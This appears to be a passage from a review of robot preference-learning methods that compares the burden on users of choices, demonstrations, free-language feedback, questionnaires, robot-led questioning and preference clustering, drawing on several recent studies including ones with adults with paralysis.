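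*DexDirect* (2026) reports the same pattern. People rated their overall workload at 2.0 when they moved the robot directly, compared with 3.1 and 3.8 for two systems that they steered remotely. Moving the arm took physical effort, but people didn't have to work out how their movements would translate into the robot's. A comparison between choices and demonstrations therefore depends heavily on how people demonstrate.

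### Ten adults with paralysis

Many people who could benefit from an assistive robot cannot guide a robot arm. Shankar and colleagues studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, with an average age of 45. Their conditions included stroke, spinal cord injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerves that control movement. On a clinical measure of independence, they averaged 48 out of 91 for motor abilities and 34 out of 35 for cognitive ones.

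Participants watched videos of a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, fetching objects for a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. They had to convey how fast it should move, how often it should notify them and how much distance it should keep. Each person used three methods, in an order that varied between participants:

- **Questionnaire:** they selected a level for each setting in seven parts of the task. This took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
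- **Pairwise comparison:** they chose between two configurations at a time. The researchers stopped them after 30 minutes, when they had completed about 41 of the 153 pairs.
- **Free language:** they watched the task in phases and said or typed what they thought of it. This took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average, and their comments ranged from 4 to 226 words.

Free language scored better than pairwise comparison on all six NASA-TLX ratings. It also scored better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and perceived performance, but slightly worse on effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the worse scores to one participant, who was exhausted from completing the pairwise comparisons just before. Without this person, free language scored better on both. The explanation is plausible, but in a group of ten, removing one person after seeing the results can easily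 reverse a small difference. Shankar and colleagues call the reduction in workload significant in the abstract, but report no statistical test for it in the results section.

The pairwise method was especially laborious because it aimed to cover every pair instead of selecting a few informative ones. Shankar and colleagues argue that even systems that select their pairs are too demanding for people with paralysis, but they did not test such a system. The study shows that comparing every pair is exhausting, but leaves open whether free language is easier than the best choice-based methods.

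Each comparison took about 44 seconds, so finishing all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Ten well-chosen comparisons would take just over seven minutes, about a minute longer than free language. Ten may be enough for a simple task, since two to four were usually enough in the dish-stacking study. But those participants did not have paralysis, so a short, actively chosen series still needs testing with people who do.

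### How the robot used free language

A remark such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" doesn't say when the robot should slow down or by how much. In pilot tests, Shankar and colleagues found that translating comments directly into rules caused severe logical errors, so they divided the work into steps:

1. A language model sorts the comments and the user's background into categories from a framework that occupational therapists use, such as physical abilities, habits and surroundings.
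2. For each phase of the task, it proposes a default setting, any exceptions and a reason for each. For example, the robot might keep a medium distance by default but a larger one when it approaches from the side, because the user said that this made them uncomfortable.
3. It turns these statements into a decision tree for each setting, made up of yes-or-no questions about the situation.
4. The software repeats the process ten times, and a second language model picks the set of trees with the fewest structural faults. If none is faultless, a person reviews the results.

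Two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences and found each one correctly represented in the trees. Three occupational therapists judged the resulting behaviour safe and consistent with what participants had said, and the participants were largely willing to use it. However, nobody compared these rules with those from the other two methods. Free language was less work than comparing every pair, but the study can't show whether it helped the robot learn people's preferences more accurately.

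The questionnaire was the fastest method. When a robot has three settings that people can name, a form may be enough. Shankar and colleagues object that researchers have to write a new form for every new ability or situation. A form also can't cover features that people can't name.

The work involved in using free language also depends on how someone communicates. All the participants could speak or type. Someone who types ten words a minute with an eye tracker would need over seven minutes to write the average comment of 73 words, but could choose between two videos with a single selection. For some users, then, the ranking of the three methods could reverse. Dennler and colleagues suggest studying how preference learning could work with eye trackers and with devices that people operate by sipping and puffing.

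### Knowing what to teach, and being interrupted

When users describe their preferences in their own words, they have to think of everything the robot needs to know. Someone who gives a four-word comment may have no complaints, or may not realise what else would be useful. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, call this work *knowledge-gap monitoring*, which means keeping track of what the robot still doesn't know and worrying about leaving something out.

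In one study, 18 people wearing smart glasses tidied household objects and taught a robot facts such as who owns a cup and what that person drinks from it. Each person tidied three sets of five objects. For one set, they decided what to tell the robot; for another, the robot asked questions afterwards; and for the third, it asked questions while they tidied. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, where higher means more burden.

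| Burden | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Monitoring what the robot doesn't know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Overall workload was nearly identical across the three methods, but the sources of that work differed. Participants did much less monitoring when the robot asked the questions. To answer questions after the task, they had to recall what they had done with each object, and one participant went back to the table to look. Questions during the task required much less recall but seemed more disruptive. The evidence on interruption is tentative. Asking during the task scored significantly worse than asking afterwards in a direct comparison, but the overall test found no significant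 difference among the three methods.

Eleven of the 18 participants most preferred being asked questions during the task, five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves. Some accepted interruptions because they then didn't have to recall details or worry about omissions later. Others wanted to finish tidying and then answer somewhere comfortable. A robot could accommodate both groups by letting users postpone questions.

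Robot-led questioning did not remove all the uncertainty. One participant couldn't tell whether the robot had skipped a topic because the topic was unimportant or had simply overlooked it. Another complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer but didn't say what the answer was. People who choose from menus may have the same doubts, since the robot decides what to ask and rarely says what it has left out.

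The participants were 19 to 33 years old and mostly familiar with such technology, and they tidied a simulated home with objects that weren't their own. They taught facts, which may be easier to state than a preference between two arm movements. The results on monitoring probably apply to other kinds of teaching, but the best time to ask may differ.

### Choosing the type of question by its cost

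Most systems ask only one type of question or follow a fixed order, such as a few demonstrations and then comparisons. In *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023), the robot decides each time whether to request a demonstration, a correction, a choice between two behaviours, or a yes-or-no judgement of one behaviour.

The software finds the most informative question of each type and then selects the type with the highest value of

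$$\frac{I_i}{\log \lambda_i},$$

where $I_i$ is the information gain of the best question of type $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is that type's cost to the user. The researchers set the costs by hand: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a choice and 5 for a yes-or-no answer.

The logarithm reduces the disadvantage of questions that take longer to answer. A demonstration takes four times as long as a yes-or-no answer, but it needs to be only 1.86 times as informative for the robot to select it. The choice also depends on the unit of time. Suppose the best demonstration is worth 1.5 bits and takes 20 minutes, while the best yes-or-no question is worth 0.9 bits and takes 5 minutes. The robot asks the yes-or-no question if the designer enters these times in minutes, but requests the demonstration if the designer enters them in seconds. Dividing by the time itself, rather than its logarithm,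 would make the choice independent of the unit.

When the robot ignored how much effort each type of question takes, it typically requested one demonstration and then switched to choices. When it took effort into account, it asked more yes-or-no questions. Averaged across the test domains, it learned more accurately than systems limited to one type of question, both overall and relative to the effort its questions were assumed to take. But Fitzgerald and colleagues used a simulated teacher, so these results don't show whether people would find the mixture less tiring. Switching between types might itself take effort.

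Realistic estimates of effort would also have to vary between people. Merker and colleagues' participants rated guiding an arm as eight times as physically demanding as choosing, but their other ratings of the two were close. Someone with paralysis may be unable to guide the arm, while someone who enjoys demonstrating may find 20 comparisons tedious. A robot could start with average estimates and adjust them according to how long each user takes to answer and how often they skip questions. Skipping is easy to allow, and participants in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* could skip any question whose answer they were unsure of.

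### Choices and similarity queries

No study has directly compared the burden of choices with that of similarity queries. The *SIRL* study by Bobu and colleagues came close, since the same ten people answered 100 queries of each type about the same simulated robot arm, but the paper doesn't report times or workload for either. Everyone also answered the similarity queries first, so any difference could have come from practice or fatigue.

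A fair comparison would randomise the order and count the later users who benefit from features learned from similarity answers. Suppose that 1,000 similarity answers take 27 seconds each, or seven and a half hours, and that the resulting features save every later user ten 27-second choices. The time saved would equal the time spent after 100 users. Nobody has measured how many choices real users would save, so the actual number of users needed could be much lower or higher.

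Researchers also haven't yet compared free language with actively chosen pairs, or had the same people teach both by choosing and by guiding a robot arm. The table below lists the demands on users that they have measured. The workload scores come from different scales and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What the user does | Measured cost | What the robot learns | Who was tested |
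|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Picks the better motion | Workload 17.4 and physical demand 3.8 for 20 answers | Weights | 12 people (Merker and colleagues) |
| Every possible pair | Compares all configurations | About 44 seconds per pair; unfinished after 30 minutes | Preferences between configurations | 10 adults with paralysis (Shankar and colleagues) |
| Ranking of three | Orders three behaviours | Ease of use 4.87 to 5.50, depending on the algorithm | Weights | 14 students (Dennler and colleagues) |
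| Similarity query | Picks the two most alike of three | No time or workload reported for 100 answers | Features | 10 people, mostly technical (Bobu and colleagues) |
| Browsing | Tries behaviours from a list | 9 seconds per behaviour, 11 minutes in total | Features | 25 people (the Kuri study) |
| Guided demonstration | Moves the arm by hand | Workload 24.2 and physical demand 31.7 for six demonstrations | Weights | 12 people with some robot experience (*Robots That Know What to Ask*) |
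| Joystick demonstration | Steers the arm remotely | 26 to 65 seconds each; mental demand 3.9 out of 7 | A motion to repeat | 8 people (Vanc and colleagues) |
| Questionnaire | Selects a level for each setting | 4 minutes 10 seconds | Named settings | 10 adults with paralysis (Shankar and colleagues) |
| Free language | Comments on the robot's behaviour | 6 minutes 16 seconds | Rules for named settings | The same 10 adults |
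| Questions during a task | Answers aloud while tidying | Workload 3.09 and interruption 3.20 out of 7 | Facts about objects | 18 people (Hu and colleagues) |
| Mixed question types | Gives whichever answer the robot requests | None; researchers set the costs by hand | Weights | Simulated teachers only (Fitzgerald and colleagues) |

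## Can the robot help users to give better answers?

People can't attend to every feature at once, so when they answer they may miss differences that matter to them. A robot can tell them what to watch, show them differences that are hard to see, or let them answer in words. It can also use other people's answers to fill in what a user's own answers leave out.

Such help can distort answers as well as improve them. An aid reveals a preference if it lets the user notice or express something they would care about anyway, but it steers the user if their answer depends on what the aid happened to emphasise.

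### Finding out what earlier teaching missed

Merker and colleagues (October 2026) start with a robot that has already learned something from demonstrations. They reuse a method from *Robots That Know What to Ask* to find out which features the demonstrations neglected. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it nearly constant across demonstrations. Suppose that in four demonstrations a mug passes 10, 11, 9 and 10 cm above the table, but 20, 60, 35 and 75 cm from the laptop. The demonstrator was probably controlling the height. The demonstrations can't show whether the demonstrator doesn't care about the laptop or had too much else to think about.

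Because some features naturally vary more than others, the software simulates demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it, then checks which group the real demonstrations resemble. It also prompts a language model ten times per feature to judge whether a typical person would consider that feature necessary for the task, and uses the majority answer. It then classifies each feature as well taught, neglected or irrelevant.

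If all the demonstrations happened to follow similar routes, the distance from the laptop might hardly vary, and the detector could wrongly classify this as careful teaching.

### Aiming the questions and the user's attention

The software then builds a new starting belief about the weights, which Merker and colleagues call the *informed prior*. It is a bell-shaped distribution,

$$b(w) \propto \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(w-\mu)^\top \Lambda\,(w-\mu)\big),$$

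where $\mu$ holds the best estimate of each weight and $\Lambda$ sets how firmly the robot holds to it. Suppose the demonstrator kept the mug well away from the laptop but paid no attention to a person nearby, and an apple lay on the table:

| Feature | Status | Best estimate of its weight | How firmly the robot holds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | Well taught | The value learned from the demonstrations | As firmly as before |
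| Distance from the person | Neglected | 0 | Not at all, so the belief is flat |
| Distance from the apple | Irrelevant | 0 | Typically as firmly as for a well-taught feature, but less so if the language model's ten verdicts disagreed |

The standard approach keeps the robot's belief from the demonstrations unchanged, so the robot may have to use its first questions to correct that belief. Suppose the demonstrations leave the robot 95% sure that the distance from the person doesn't matter. The user picks the more distant path with probability 0.88 if the distance matters and 0.5 if it doesn't. The user then has to pick the more distant path six times before the robot's probability that the distance matters rises above 50%.

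With the informed prior, most of the robot's uncertainty is about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain favours pairs of motions that differ in those features. The robot also tells the user that it is uncertain about the distance from the person and asks them to focus on it. The software then treats the answer as evidence about that feature alone.

Merker and colleagues first tested the informed prior without explanations. Simulated users each gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. There were two scenes, one with a mug of coffee and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. The score was the average true reward of the 20 motions that the robot rated highest. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard approach after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain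 was 30.8%, after four questions, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. If the software wrongly labelled a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot lost what it had learned about that feature and started with a lower score.

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee scene under all four combinations of prior (standard or informed) and explanations (with or without). Each combination involved two tasks of ten questions.

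| Condition | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prior | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard prior with explanations | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed prior with explanations | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The informed prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly and by about the same amount, and combining them improved it most. Only the explanations reduced workload. They also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. Even so, participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly. Some participants liked knowing what to attend to, while others wanted to balance the features themselves or weren't sure how much priority to give the feature named in the explanation.

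The study tested the method under favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features, so detection errors could not affect the results. They also simulated the incomplete demonstrations and told participants the four objectives: keep the mug upright, low, away from the laptop and away from the person. The results show that explanations help people apply objectives they are given, but not whether explanations help people express their own.

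### How narrowing attention can backfire

Suppose a user's true weights are 0.8 for distance from the laptop and 0.6 for distance from the person. Path A passes 10 cm farther from the person than path B, but 10 cm closer to the laptop. If the user weighs both distances, they will usually choose path B, and the robot learns that the laptop matters more to them. If the robot asks them to focus on the person, they choose path A, as would anyone who cares even slightly about distance from the person. The robot then learns that the user wants more distance from the person, but not how much distance from the laptop they would give up for it.

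More answers of this kind can make the robot's estimate worse. Merker and colleagues limit the weights so that their squares add up to at most 1. If the robot's estimate for the person grows to 0.9, its estimate for the laptop can be at most 0.44. The robot will then move closer to the laptop to stay farther from the person, which is the opposite of what this user wants.

In the simulations with one neglected feature, the informed prior with explanations scored best after a few questions, but its score then fell. With two neglected features, it scored about as well as the informed prior without explanations. The standard approach eventually scored lower with explanations than without them.

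The human participants did better with explanations even under the standard prior. This may be because people, unlike simulated users, don't weigh every feature correctly without help, so the simulations may underestimate how much guidance helps people. Ten questions per task may also have been too few for the later decline to appear.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* found a similar narrowing when 12 people guided a real arm. When the robot named one feature, participants' demonstrations varied more in the others, probably partly because the researchers had told them to focus only on what the robot didn't understand. The robot's explanations improved the learned reward only when the software accounted for this shift in attention. When the software treated all the demonstrations alike, the learned reward became slightly worse than it had been before the new demonstrations.

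Merker and colleagues suggest asking the user to consider more features each time the robot resolves one, but they don't say when to do this or whether changing the instructions would confuse people. A simpler option would be to explain only the first few questions and then let users weigh all the features together.

An explanation can also influence the user's answer. A request to focus on the laptop implies that the laptop matters, so a user who doesn't mind where the mug goes may still feel obliged to pick the more distant path. The robot will then record a preference the user doesn't have. *Robots That Know What to Ask* sensibly proposes asking first whether the feature matters to the user.

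The language model's estimate of what a typical person needs creates the opposite risk. Suppose someone wants the mug kept away from a marker because the marker has no cap. If the model rates the marker as irrelevant, the robot starts by giving it a weight near zero. The user's unexplained answers can gradually correct this weight, but when the user explains an answer by referring to the laptop, the software ignores anything that answer might reveal about the marker.

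### Showing differences that users would miss

A robot can also display differences between motions without telling the user which to focus on. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated arm moved cans from a table to a bin. Participants struggled to settle on criteria, partly because they didn't yet know what the robot could do. One initially thought the arm must never knock a can over, but changed his priorities after seeing it pick up a fallen can. Participants also missed details, such as a can lightly hitting the table, and lost concentration during the task, which one called "incredibly tedious".

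The researchers designed the FARPLS interface to address all three problems:

- **Criteria:** it starts with pairs that differ clearly, so that users see the range of behaviour early.
- **Details:** buttons replay key moments, such as a collision or the point where the arm releases the can. Charts show the feature in which each motion is most unusual compared with the rest of the collection.
- **Concentration:** it regularly repeats an earlier pair. It praises users who give the same answer again and suggests a break to those who don't.

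In the evaluation, 21 people used FARPLS and another 21 used a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. Each person judged 105 pairs, plus ten repeats.

| Measure | FARPLS | Plain interface |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 89% | 79% |
| Total labelling time | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.00 | 3.28 |
| Ease of establishing criteria (1 to 7) | 5.62 | 4.67 |
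| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.19 | 4.95 |

People worked for longer and were less bored, but did not find the task significantly more mentally demanding. All the other differences were significant. In interviews, 18 of the 21 people with the plain interface said they had overlooked power use, 14 had overlooked contact force, and eight had overlooked how the gripper lined up with the can.

Users can't see contact force in a video, so telling them about it can reveal a preference for gentle handling. But the charts show whichever feature is statistically most unusual, which may not be one the user cares about. A user who always picks the motion with the better number on the chart would also answer very consistently.

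The higher consistency is therefore weak evidence of better answers. FARPLS also praised people for repeating their earlier answers, which is what the researchers measured. The plain interface gave no such praise, so the praise may account for some of the improvement. Lyu and colleagues had too little data to train a reward model, so they couldn't test whether a robot would learn more from labels collected with FARPLS.

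Showing people a number can change their choices even when their goal stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a delivery game in which they lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared short routes. One group saw each route's score so far, another saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and a third saw neither. The two measures can favour different routes, since a vehicle that collects a coin may have the higher score while heading away from its destination.

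Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but each group's choices fitted the number it was shown significantly better than did the choices of the group that saw no numbers. In another experiment, changing only the wording of the question shifted people's answers in some settings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful. Software that assumes people judge routes by a certain measure learns more accurately when they do. In the game, everyone knew the goal, so the researchers could check whether the learned reward led to good play. Nobody can run the same check on personal taste. If a chart of power use appears beside two handovers, a researcher can't tell from the answer alone whether the user cares about power or has followed the chart. It would help to have users judge the robot's final behaviour without the charts.

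### Letting the user name the difference

With *comparative language feedback*, the user watches one motion and says how it should change, for example "move slower". *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns such phrases into directions in a learned feature space.

They train the software on pairs of motions, each with a phrase describing how the second differs from the first. One neural network converts the motions into lists of numbers, $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$, and a language model converts the phrase into a list of the same length, $\psi$. Training minimises

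$$-\log \sigma\big(\psi^\top(\phi_B-\phi_A)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The loss falls as the phrase's direction gets closer to the direction of the change from the first motion to the second. If the two numbers were speed and clearance, "move slower" would point along (−1, 0) and "keep farther away" along (0, 1). At this stage the phrases only describe how the motions differ and don't express anyone's preferences.

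When a user later says "move slower", the software adds the phrase's direction to the motion they watched, which gives an imaginary slower motion. It then learns from two kinds of comparison. The user presumably prefers the slower motion to the original, and probably also prefers it to the motions that other phrases would have produced, because they could have used those phrases instead.

This second assumption can add a lot of information. Suppose the robot thinks a user is equally likely to want slower handovers, with weights (−2, 0), or wider ones, with weights (0, 2). If it uses only the comparison with the original, "move slower" raises its belief that the user wants slower handovers from 0.50 to 0.64. If it also assumes that the user preferred "move slower" to "keep farther away", that belief rises to 0.93. But a user who wants both changes and happens to mention speed first would mislead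 the robot.

Ten people used both this method and ordinary choices to teach a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without hitting a pan. They gave 20 answers of each type. After every five answers, they rated the motion that the robot currently ranked highest.

Hirota and colleagues report that language scored 23.9% higher on average in the final survey, and that its ratings over the whole session were significantly better. Users took 11.3% less time per answer with language, even though they had to type, because they watched one motion instead of two. Nine of the ten users considered language time-efficient, and only one said the same of choices. But eight found choices convenient, compared with six for language, so saving time didn't necessarily make answering feel easier.

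The robot selected the motions at random for both methods, so the study doesn't show that language is better than well-chosen comparisons. In a further study with ten people, choosing the motions by information gain raised survey scores by 8.31% over random selection, but the robot's rated motions did not improve significantly. The collection held only 32 motions, which left little room for selection to help.

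Letting users comment in their own words steers them less than having the robot name a feature, because they decide what to mention. The software can still misinterpret what they say. Its training phrases for the real arm covered only speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon, so it has to interpret a complaint about the elbow using a feature space learned from those three topics. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to objects included in its training, and that it does not yet handle vague remarks such as "Be careful around that stove." Training also maps all phrases to vectors of about the same length in the feature space, so the software can't use length to distinguish "a touch slower" from "much slower". If the robot showed users how it had interpreted a phrase, they could correct mistakes before these affected the learned reward.

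### Borrowing answers from other people

A robot can also ask a new user fewer questions if it already knows what similar people want. PREC, the clustering method in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026), starts from features shared by all users and a fixed number of groups. It then repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains their answers.
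2. It retrains each group's reward, mainly on the answers of its own members. Everyone else's answers count for 5% as much, so that a small group doesn't depend entirely on a few noisy labels.

The researchers tested PREC on 30 scripted users who labelled short clips of simulated walking robots as good or bad. In one task, the users differed in how much they valued energy efficiency, posture and a regular gait. With 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC generally did much better than a separate reward for each user or a single reward for everyone. With 500 labels per user, separate rewards gave the highest average satisfaction.

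All 30 users helped to form the groups, so the experiment didn't test how quickly PREC could place a newcomer, but the mathematics suggests that it could be quick. Suppose three groups are equally common, and their rewards give each of a newcomer's answers a probability of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. After four answers, the probability that the newcomer belongs to the first group is 85%. The robot can then use everything it learned from that group's members.

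Grouping doesn't steer a user's answers, but it fills in the answers they haven't given with those of other people, which can be wrong for someone with unusual preferences. Suppose each of a newcomer's answers has a probability of only 0.5 under the first group's reward, 0.4 under the second's and 0.3 under the third's. Because the robot compares the groups only with one another, after ten answers it gives the first group a 90% probability of being the right one, although that group's reward predicts the newcomer's answers no better than a coin toss.

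Averages can hide such users. In simulations with a four-legged robot, PREC averaged a satisfaction score of 0.468, but the least satisfied 30% of users averaged only 0.165. The gap was smaller in the other three tasks. In one task, the researchers varied how many labels each person gave. With few labels, a single reward for everyone gave the least satisfied users the best or nearly the best results. With more labels, the single reward's results for these users fell sharply.

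Adding groups would suit more people's tastes, but the company deploying the robot has to test a separate policy for each. For powered exoskeletons, US rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep the number of groups small. A robot could protect users with unusual preferences by checking how well their assigned group predicts their next few answers. If the predictions are poor, it should ask more questions and fit a reward to that person, or at least tell them that none of its settings matches what they want.
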